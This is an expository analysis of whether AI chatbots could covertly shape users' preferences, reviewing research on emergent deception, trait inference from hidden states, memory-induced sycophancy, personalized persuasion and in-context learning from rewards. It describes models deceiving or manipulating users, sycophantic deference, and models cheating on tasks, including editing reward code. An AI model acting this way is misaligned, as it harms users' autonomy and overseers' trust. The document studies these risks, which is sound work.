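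The main early statement of the argument is Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 blog post *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, observes that models tend to acquire abilities that help them predict their training text. People plan what they write, even if only how to end the paragraph, and novels and histories follow characters who pursue goals over years. A model that can represent those plans will predict the text better, so even a model trained only to predict the next word should learn many of the abilities that planning requires.

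The post also contains an early version of premise 2. In a short conversation, a model can only use strategies that work on the average person, but in a longer one it can infer the user's politics, background, fears and desires, and use them as leverage.

Steinhardt then imagines a personal assistant whose task is to maximize its user's long-term success and well-being. These can conflict, as when a rewarding job is also stressful. The assistant could resolve the conflict by talking the user into standards of success that are easier to satisfy, perhaps by gradually encouraging the desired behaviour, in ways the user would reject if he noticed them. This is preference shaping, even though the assistant was given a benevolent goal. But the example assumes premise 4, because that goal is long-term from the start.

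Steinhardt points out that a model able to represent plans need not use them to pursue anything, but he lists ways it might come to do so. Reinforcement learning can extend the model's horizon from one word to a whole reply. Developers can train a model on chains of reasoning selected for reaching the right answer. A prompt can also bring out a persona with its own goals. His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to a user that the year was 2022 and suggested that his phone was malfunctioning. Sydney was manipulative but not subtle, and the episode shows no sign of a plan to change what the user wanted.

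His calculation about deception resembles the one for an uncertain Bob. Suppose a good honest answer gets a rating of 6 out of 7, an undetected deception gets 6.5, and a detected one gets 1. Deception then gets a higher average rating than honesty only if it goes undetected more than 91% of the time. A model might therefore show almost no serious deception until it was very good at it. The same could be true of influence strategies that backfire when users notice them. If so, their absence from today's models would be only mildly reassuring.

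*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a simpler route to manipulation, which doesn't require the model to plan while in use. Internet text contains a lot of manipulation, which is hard to filter out because it can be subtle. A model may imitate it when a prompt calls for it, and training on human approval could then add an incentive to win that approval by whatever means work.

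A more recent version appears in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours models that learn individual users' preferences. The paper warns that such a model could gradually move a user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system's own objectives end up looking like the user's wishes. The warning assumes that the model knows exactly which arguments and emotional appeals will work on a given person. The paper also doesn't explain how the model would discover a slow strategy or come to have such objectives, although a company that wanted to sell something could supply the objectives.

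### Imitating persuasion and planning it

One objection applies to every version of the argument that relies on planning. Human writing is full of persuasion, so a model can produce persuasive text by continuing familiar patterns, without representing what its listener believes or working out how a remark will change her. Impressive results in persuasion experiments would then support premise 1 but provide almost no evidence about premise 3.

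Moore and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. They define planning theory of mind as using a causal model of another person's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them through interaction. In each game, the target knew only some of the facts about three proposals, and the persuader could reveal others. The target began by preferring the wrong proposal and would prefer another wrong one if it learned everything, so the persuader had to reveal the right facts and hold back others to win.

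In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and could not be swayed by rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, did very well when the researchers told it what the target knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it won 6% of games, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%.

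In the second experiment, people played the target's role with assigned values, and o3's weakness largely disappeared. o3 wasn't told what these people knew or wanted, but it persuaded them in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same messages from o3 would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. This was partly because people were helpful. They volunteered what they cared about and were willing to choose the persuader's proposal when they lost nothing by doing so. o3 also gave them a lot of information and asked very few questions.

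These results count against the idea that o3 persuades by working out a plan for each listener. They are weaker evidence against the wider argument, because o3 is no longer a current model and it failed at eliciting information. It did well when the information was in its context, and a chatbot with months of stored conversations may already have much of what o3 failed to ask for. But o3 needed only one well-chosen message to win when it had that information, so its success is not evidence that it can plan over many turns.

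In a third experiment, people used their own values, estimated from a short survey, and persuasion was even more successful. Moore and colleagues think the persuaders were probably changing both what people knew and how much they cared about different outcomes. The survey measured values only roughly, and the experiment didn't show that any change lasted. But if they're right, a model may be able to shift what people value, at least briefly, without planning to.

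The Bob example suggests a way to detect planning. Suppose an influenced Bob scored the conspiracy material at +20 instead of +100. Influencing him would then produce a higher total score only over 13 steps or more, so a planner told of the change would stop doing it over shorter periods. There would be no particular reason to expect a model that was merely imitating persuasive people to stop.

Steinhardt's post partly answers the objection, since imitating people who plan may itself require some planning. One could accept this and still argue that predicting the next step of a character's scheme is different from forming a scheme about the user.

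Imitation could also get round some of the difficulty of exploration. People have written a great deal about slow influence, in accounts of courtship, salesmanship and recruitment into cults. Once a model has started to follow one of these familiar patterns, each next move may be quite likely. If the probability of each move rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the model completes a five-move strategy about one time in three, without calculating where it leads. But the model could only use strategies that people have already written about, and it could easily persist with one that didn't suit the user. It would need to do some planning to devise a new strategy for a particular person and to know when to abandon it.

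## Inferring a person's traits from context, and what this adds to persuasion

A model can imitate persuasive writing without knowing anything about its reader. But to tailor a strategy to a particular user, it has to infer the user's traits from its context, and users reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to.

### From cues to an estimate

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are easily led. One user asks the chatbot to pick a restaurant for her, accepts its first suggestion, and later mentions that a friend once talked her into buying a timeshare. Suppose also that easily led users are five times as likely as other users to give each of these cues, and that the cues are independent within each group.

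Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, each cue then multiplies the odds by five. After $n$ cues,

$$\frac{P(\text{easily led} \mid n \text{ cues})}{P(\text{not easily led} \mid n \text{ cues})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 5^n$$

| Cues | Odds | Probability that she is easily led |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| 2 | 25 to 49 | 34% |
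| 3 | 125 to 49 | 72% |
| 4 | 625 to 49 | 93% |

Three ordinary remarks raise the probability from 2% to about 72%, though any one of them alone would have left it below 10%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If all three cues have the same cause, such as the user being tired that evening, the second and third add almost nothing and the probability should stay near 9%. If easily led users are only twice as likely as others to give each cue, three cues make it 14%. A model that relied on a stereotype of gullible people could easily overrate the cues and be far too confident that a user is easily led.

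Even a rough estimate could be useful to a planner. With three steps left, a planner needed an 82.5% probability that Bob was persuadable, which would take four such cues. With ten steps left and the option to stop after one bad step, it needed only about 14%, which would take two. After two cues, it would be wrong about roughly two users in three but would still gain on average.

A language model need not do this calculation explicitly. Training rewards it for predicting text, and a teenager and a retired engineer will continue the same sentence differently, so a model that picks up signs of who is writing will predict better. The resulting estimates may still be inaccurate. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training had also taught the model which users to target, whereas a model in use would have to work this out with fixed weights.

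### Estimates that a model does not state

A model can hold such an estimate without ever writing it down. As it reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. If the model has registered that the user is probably elderly, some pattern in these numbers should differ from the pattern for a young user. A linear probe is a simple formula that looks for such a pattern. For a hidden state $h$, it calculates

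$$P(\text{the user has the trait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + k)}}$$

Researchers choose the numbers $v$ and $k$ so that the formula gives the right answers for a set of users whose traits they know, and then test it on other users.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user. In a deliberately contrived example, a user says they like the gym and heavy weights, and the model has to fill in a Wikipedia-style infobox that includes the user's gender. The researchers traced the model's guess back to particular neurons.

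In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to build a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had apparently concluded about them. Their probes had accuracies between 91% and 98%, but those figures are less impressive than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a probe can score well simply because the text gives the answer away. Garg therefore compares a probe's score $R$ with a floor $F$, the best score that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling $C$, the best score that the full input allows:

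$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, a probe that scores 0.6 has recovered 83% of what the model could have added, but only 33% if the floor is 0.55. For the dashboard, Garg found that users' wording alone predicted their demographics almost as well as the probes did, so the probes' accuracy cannot establish that the model had formed a user model.

This objection matters less for persuasion than for research on how models work. If a user's wording reveals her traits, a model that reads it has the information it needs. It is still unclear whether that information changes what the model does, and a probe cannot settle the question.

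*It's How You Ask* (2026) compares how a user's writing style and name affect a model's answers. The researchers gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same requests written in styles associated with men or women and signed with male or female names. Probes identified the writing style with over 97% accuracy, but picked up the gender of the name much more weakly. The style changed the model's answers, but the name had no effect. A user who never mentions her gender may therefore get different answers because of how she writes.

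Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's estimate of the user and observing the effect. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the users in some 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, such as whether a user trusts AI or is sceptical of it, and recorded the probabilities of its answers. They then compressed the model's hidden state for each conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy answered the questions much as the first had.

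Changing those numbers in the right direction flipped Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. Changing them in the right direction could also alter which film the model recommended for the same prompt. The edits were imprecise, and on average they also flipped 37% of the model's answers about other traits. Still, the estimate clearly affected what the model wrote.

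The same experiments cast doubt on some earlier results. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy, but the users were invented and introduced themselves in a few lines. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on similar artificial cues and measured their F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on further artificial cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that kind of text.

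All these scores from Holmov and colleagues measure how well a probe recovers the model's beliefs about the user, whether or not those beliefs are true. Many of the beliefs seem to be defaults. On average, the three models' representations pointed to a male, European, middle-income, apolitical user, and varied much less between users than one might expect. Holmov and colleagues also cite work by Zhong and colleagues at the research organization Transluce, who found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who the user seems to be, but rarely mention this.

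### How good the guesses are

Researchers were guessing people's traits from their writing long before chatbots. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models have made guesses about traits such as location, age, income and sex more accurate and easier to produce in bulk. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test, which follows early work by Staab and colleagues. An attacker gives a model someone's writing and a list of attributes, and the score is the number of attributes the model gets right. A chatbot has an advantage over this attacker because its users keep writing to it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what a model can infer about a person may accumulate over repeated interactions.

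Inferring traits from ordinary conversations is harder than one might expect, since people mostly use chatbots to get something done. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on two smaller models, from the Gemma and Llama families, beat simple baselines at identifying users' demographic groups only in some later layers.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most realistic test of what a long chat history reveals. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then read each student's history and described the student's political views. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

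The sample is small, both models are well behind today's best, and the students may have been generous or harsh judges. Still, after two weeks of ordinary use, a fairly cheap model had a rough idea of most people's politics. These studies don't show whether a model could also tell how easily a real person is led, because none of them checked that against how people responded to influence.

### What memory does to a model's answers

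Jain and colleagues also measured how the context changed the models' advice. They gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had another model judge whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. Adding a short memory profile of a student increased uncritical agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

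Some of this agreement did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic and had nothing to do with the student. Information about the user did seem to matter for explanations of political topics, which moved toward a student's own views only where the model had inferred those views correctly. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is what one would expect if the inference caused the slant, but it isn't proof, because students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed from the others in some other way.

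Memory software adds problems of its own. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST, in which a simulated user expresses a plausible misconception in one conversation and a model later answers a question on which that misconception would lead it astray. They counted how often a model that had given the right answer without any context switched to the user's wrong one. For GPT-5.2 the rates were:

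| What the model had in its context | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from the memory system MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from the memory system Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Bensal and colleagues report increases of up to 40% (apparently percentage points) over the baseline with the whole conversation. On the moral questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect on science questions was far smaller.

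A few notes swayed models more than the conversation they came from, probably because the notes recorded what the user believed but omitted much of what the assistant had said in reply. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the misconception or criticized it, but when the user had admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Models also deferred to the notes when the user had been right, and the memory systems then led them to correct 72% to 87% of their initially wrong moral answers.

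Some agents also decide what to record about a user. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right and wants to follow a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this preference in the user's profile. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method. The agent's guide still tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

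Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. In 38.8% of runs the note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled rule. The agents chose which claims to save, and might have favoured those they were already inclined to accept, which would exaggerate the effect of saving. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs with no saved note, so the notes probably caused much of the harm. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-5.4 failed in roughly two thirds of runs and GPT-6-Sol in about a seventh.

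In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for why models rely so heavily on notes. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it writes. Even after adjusting for length, they found that stored notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved notes that had nothing to do with the question. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61% on the benchmark, which penalizes irrelevant, repetitive and sycophantic personalization.

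*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate across 18 models of 97% in tests of whether stored beliefs made a model sycophantic, and 53% in tests of whether memories intruded on unrelated topics. The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. They do show that such combinations are easy to find and work on nearly every model.

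### Adapting to a user and changing her

A model that tells a user what she already thinks has adapted to her, and this requires no plan to change her. The DR-MDP, the formal model in which a person's cognitive state $\theta$ can change, makes the distinction clear. Let $b(\theta)$ be the model's estimate of the user's current state. A model that merely adapts chooses the reply $a$ that she will probably like best:

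$$\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_\theta(a)$$

A model that tries to shape her preferences also counts what the reply will do to her:

$$\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) \left[ R_\theta(a) + \sum_{\theta'} T(\theta' \mid \theta, a)\, V(\theta') \right]$$

Here $T(\theta' \mid \theta, a)$ is the probability that the reply moves her from state $\theta$ to state $\theta'$, and $V(\theta')$ is the model's expected total reward from her afterwards. Better knowledge of the user improves $b(\theta)$, which helps with either calculation. To calculate the second term, the model also needs information about how people change and an objective that extends beyond the next reply.

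An experiment could distinguish a model that adapts to a user's preferences from one that shapes them. Suppose a user is wondering whether to quit her job, and two replies would please her equally today, but one would also leave her more dependent on the chatbot next month. An adapting model would favor neither reply, while a shaping model would favor the one that increases her dependence if that dependence raised its later scores. None of the memory experiments offered such a choice, and simple agreement with the user is enough to explain the sycophancy they found.

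Adaptation can still change people by accident. The man with the cluttered house might have grown out of Sentimental Archiving if his assistant hadn't kept bringing it up. The memory studies don't show whether this happens, because they measured what models wrote and didn't track how users' views changed afterwards.

### Whether knowing the person helps to move her

Knowing a person helps a persuader only if different people need different treatment. Let $e(m, \theta)$ be the effect of message $m$ on someone in state $\theta$. Compared with sending everyone the best general message, perfect knowledge of each person is worth

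$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_m e(m, \theta)\right] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[e(m, \theta)\right]$$

Suppose half of a population is cautious and half is adventurous. Message A moves cautious people by 10 points and adventurous people by 8, while message B moves them by 7 and 9. Sending everyone A gives an average of 9 points. Sending each person the message that works better on their type gives 9.5, so knowing everyone's type perfectly adds only half a point. If the persuader has to guess each person's type and is right 80% of the time, the average is 9.1. At 75% accuracy, it is 9, the same as sending everyone A.

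This arithmetic may help reconcile two lines of research. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile than when they did not. That is evidence that $e(m, \theta)$ varies from person to person. But a message that suits a different kind of reader is a fairly weak baseline, and a strong general message might do nearly as well as a matched one.

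Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test with stronger comparisons. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns. They measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. First, they put the person's starting opinion and the reasons she gave for it into the model's prompt. Second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts about the person. Third, they trained a separate reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade her, using all of this information. On average, personalization added less than half a point, and no method added more than one.

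| What changed | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model to pick the most persuasive reply, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

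Instructing the model to provide information raised the total effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both depend on engaging with the listener's values and experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The small effect of personalization, 0.43 points, is only what advance information adds to a conversation, because even the models without that information could learn about the person as they talked. It may be much less than everything a model gains from knowing about someone. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. Some of that advantage could come from responding to the individual, but a conversation also gives a model room for more facts, and the comparison doesn't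 separate the two. The advance information was also limited to an opinion, a short explanation and at most nine facts, while a chatbot with persistent memory might have months of conversations.

A longer history may not help much, however, even when a system learns how to use it. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. They trained a system to search a poster's old posts and comments, which averaged 784 records, and write a profile of the poster. A model then used the profile to predict whether a given comment would change the poster's mind.

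With these profiles, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score rose from 33% to 47%. But F1 depends on how readily a model predicts success. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a comment that worked above one that didn't, rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o mini's AUC fell slightly. General-purpose profiles from earlier methods sometimes made predictions worse than having no profile. Hundreds of old Reddit posts did little to help these models predict which argument would change a particular person's mind, though private conversations may be more revealing.

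Knowing the person could matter more where a strategy works well on some people and badly on others. Suppose the planner in Bob's case has three steps left, and half of the people who look like Bob are persuadable. If it can't tell which ones, it does best to leave them all alone and collect 30 points from each. If it can tell, it influences the persuadable half for 100 points each and leaves the rest alone, for an average of 65. Political arguments seldom backfire that badly, so the experiments on them mostly test how to choose the best message and provide less evidence about choosing whom to manipulate.

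### Persuading by volume of information

Models can be very persuasive without knowing much about a person's traits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several commercial models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not train the models to persuade and, in the political conversations, only prompted them to use factual information. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win cash bonuses. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the models moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

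In a follow-up experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then restricted the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, which cut its replies from about 294 words, delivered almost instantly, to about 55 words after a minute and a half. Its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Because both restrictions applied at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

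The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the restrictions. Across all human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. With only 13 conditions, this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the effect of the restrictions also suggests they did.

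The human persuaders had the chance to read the person they were talking to. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This also fits o3's success with human listeners in Moore and colleagues' games.

These results both support and weaken the argument about preference shaping. A model can outperform experts at persuasion without being trained specifically for it, so the difficulty of learning long strategies through trial and error does not prevent strong persuasion in a single conversation. But so far that persuasion has come more from the volume of information than from insight into the individual, and supplying facts quickly requires neither a model of the user nor a plan. The models had instructions to argue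 this way, so the experiment did not test how well they could persuade by studying a person. Facts may also matter more for opinions on public policy than for what someone wants from her evenings or her friends.

The effects on opinion shrank considerably over time. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI had raised donations from a £1 bonus by 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers had, but neither effect was detectable when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later. Most of these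 people had talked to the AI only a few times, usually about a different issue each time. Nobody yet knows whether regular conversations on the same subject would sustain or increase the effect.

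## Learning from a user's reactions within the context

Suppose a companion chatbot greets a user with praise on Monday, and she stays for an hour. On Tuesday it greets her with teasing, and she stays for ten minutes. If both conversations are in its context on Wednesday, it might conclude that praise works better on her. It would have learned this by trial and error, without any change to its weights.

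### A changing policy with fixed weights

Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, or in-context RL. Let $q$ be the description of a task, $\tau_i$ the model's $i$-th attempt at it, and $r_i$ the reward for that attempt. Before attempt $t$, the context contains

$$C_t = \big(\phi(\tau_1, r_1), \dots, \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\phi$ turns an attempt and its reward into text. The model draws its next attempt from the policy $\pi_w(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$. The weights $w$ never change, so any improvement must come from the growth of $C_t$.

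For the companion chatbot, each $\tau_i$ is a conversation. Users rarely give a score, so the model usually has to infer $r_i$ from the user's tone, the length of her replies, or whether she comes back. The function $\phi$ might copy the whole conversation into the context, or keep only a short note that she likes praise.

Nothing in this definition guarantees improvement. A model may copy its earlier attempts, good and bad alike, and ignore the rewards next to them.

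The earliest systems of this kind learned how to learn during training. In 2016, Duan and colleagues introduced RL², in which a neural network attempts the same small task several times and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that it does well over the whole series. This is called meta-learning, or training that selects for how well a system learns. In algorithm distillation, a later method by Laskin and colleagues, a network learns to continue records of another algorithm's gradual improvement. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a network also improved on slot-machine problems whose best choices were the opposite of those in its training. It therefore can't just have memorized which choices were good.

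A chat model that reads its past attempts in a prompt may not have been trained to learn from them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* that existing models often make poor use of such experience, and that training can correct this. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on games such as Hangman and Minesweeper, giving it three attempts at the same puzzle and rewarding it for the number of successes. The model then did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, on a maze game and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which it had trained on.

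Counting successes over all three attempts can make it worthwhile to use the first one to explore. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every attempt can expect 0.9 successes in total. If it uses the first attempt only to explore and then succeeds 80% of the time on the other two, it can expect 1.6. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar method, which gives early attempts credit for later success and has the model reflect between attempts.

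A model with this training could apply what it learned from puzzles to a person, even though nobody had rewarded it for influencing people. That would be close to shaping preferences without being trained to. But a person who changes over three months is much harder to learn than a maze that stays the same for three quick attempts.

### Whether models learn from the rewards

Song and colleagues think that ordinary chat models can do in-context RL without special training. They had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, they added the attempt and its scores to the context. They alternated between telling the model to try something new and telling it to give the best answer it could build on its high-scoring attempts. After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with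 49% when it made independent attempts.

GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself in that experiment, so they contained no outside information about the right answer. But when Song and colleagues set all the rewards to zero, performance fell. The model also did much worse when they asked it for a different answer each time without giving rewards.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of learning from rewards. A model tried to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers that had appeared after its training data ended, so it could hardly have remembered them. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it had recovered. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while methods that relied on what the model already knew soon levelled off, although scores of this kind can also rise because a text includes more material.

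Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, left the attempts unchanged but reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts looked best, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. Qwen-3.5-9B still improved on programming problems and simulated science tasks by nearly as much as with the true rewards. Telling the model to explore or to reason about the rewards made little difference.

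In a more controlled test, six models each worked on 60 programming problems with the same five past attempts in the context but different versions of the rewards.

| Result | Model-problem pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts did not help | 213 | 59% |
| They helped, but random or reversed rewards worked at least as well as true ones | 133 | 37% |
| They helped, and true rewards worked best | 14 | 4% |

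These categories probably understate the effect of rewards somewhat. If a model solves a problem perfectly with every version of the rewards, the pair counts in the middle row, even though the problem was too easy to show any difference. Still, if the models had relied mainly on the rewards, reversing them should have lowered performance far more.

The researchers also measured how strongly Qwen-3.5-9B copied its earlier programs. Having its worst program in the context raised that program's log-probability by 0.416 per token (a token is a short piece of text). Adding a reward changed a program's log-probability by at most 0.058 per token, or about 14% as much. High rewards correctly made copying more likely, and low rewards made it less likely. But even with its true low reward attached, the worst program made up 2.5% of new answers, compared with 0.7% with no past attempts in the context.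 Moving the best program to the end of the context had a much larger effect than any reward, raising its share of new answers from 3.0% to 13.2%.

If chatbots behave like this with people, a joke that the user dislikes could make the chatbot more likely to tell a similar one later, just because the first joke is in the transcript. A long history would then strengthen the chatbot's habits without improving its strategy.

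Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. Song and colleagues found that in 29% of the heads they examined in Qwen3-32B, attention to a past answer was correlated with its reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' results, because a model can register a reward without changing its behaviour much.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are harder to reconcile with those of Kwon and colleagues. The models sorted messages into categories and were told only whether each guess was right. On bank customers' messages, which fall into 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the researchers removed or reversed the rewards, the models hardly improved.

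The difference may come from the tasks. A failed program can still contain most of a correct one, so it is useful to read even with the wrong score. But a message labeled with the wrong category is misleading, and the reward is the only sign that the label is wrong.

The models in Monea and colleagues' experiments also learned best when the software discarded every wrong guess. When it kept all the guesses, the simplest method did not learn effectively. Much of the reward's value therefore came from the software using it to choose which examples stayed in the context. A raw chat history contains the chatbot's failures as well as its successes, and these models learned worst under that condition. A memory system that recorded only what the user liked would do some of this filtering for the model.

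None of these experiments settles how well today's best models learn from rewards in context. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models and left open whether very large ones behave differently, and GPT-4.1 is an older model. The evidence seems to support a modest version of in-context RL, in which models can use rewards but often learn more from the attempts themselves.

### Reactions in words

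A person's reaction usually carries more information than a number. If a user writes "please stop asking about my sister", the chatbot doesn't need a series of experiments to work out what went wrong. When Kwon and colleagues replaced past attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, Qwen-3.5-9B no longer repeated its old programs at a higher rate than it would have produced them anyway.

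Written reflection can also lead a model to strategies it would otherwise rarely try. In experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues, it led gpt-4o-mini to find a way to cheat. More capable OpenAI models from the same year found such strategies more often and after fewer rounds of reflection. But reflection alone did not lead GPT-4o or gpt-4o-mini to the most extreme strategy, which was to edit the code that calculated the model's reward.

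This is good evidence that a model can overcome an exploration problem within its context. But the researchers chose tasks in which only cheating could earn a high reward, so the results do not show how often a model would cheat if honest work earned nearly as high a reward. The feedback was also quick and clear, whereas a chatbot that tried and failed to make someone prefer it to her friends might get no sign of the failure for weeks.

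Models can also take feedback too seriously. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even recent models will rewrite a correct program to satisfy an incorrect test result. A chatbot might likewise drop an approach that suited a user because she complained once when she was tired.

Real users' reactions are less clear-cut than test results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of real conversations for implicit feedback, such as signs that a user had wanted a clarification. Using what users had said improved models' answers to short questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

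### How many reactions a model would need

In in-context RL, the model still has to do credit assignment, working out which of its actions caused a user's reactions, but it has to do this within the context. People's reactions are just as random as in training, and the model has far fewer conversations to average over.

Suppose the companion chatbot is choosing between two approaches to the same user. One raises her satisfaction by 5 points more than the other on a 100-point scale, but her satisfaction also varies from one conversation to the next for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of trials of each approach is about

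$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7 \times 25^2}{5^2} \approx 390$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the approaches and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The looser rule used earlier, that the effect should be twice its standard error, would require only 200 trials of each approach, but a comparison that small would miss the difference about half the time. At one conversation a day, trying each approach 390 times would take more than two years.

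Larger effects or steadier reactions reduce the number quickly:

| Difference in points | Standard deviation | Trials of each approach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 390 |
| 10 | 25 | 98 |
| 5 | 10 | 63 |
| 25 | 25 | 16 |
| 25 | 10 | 3 |

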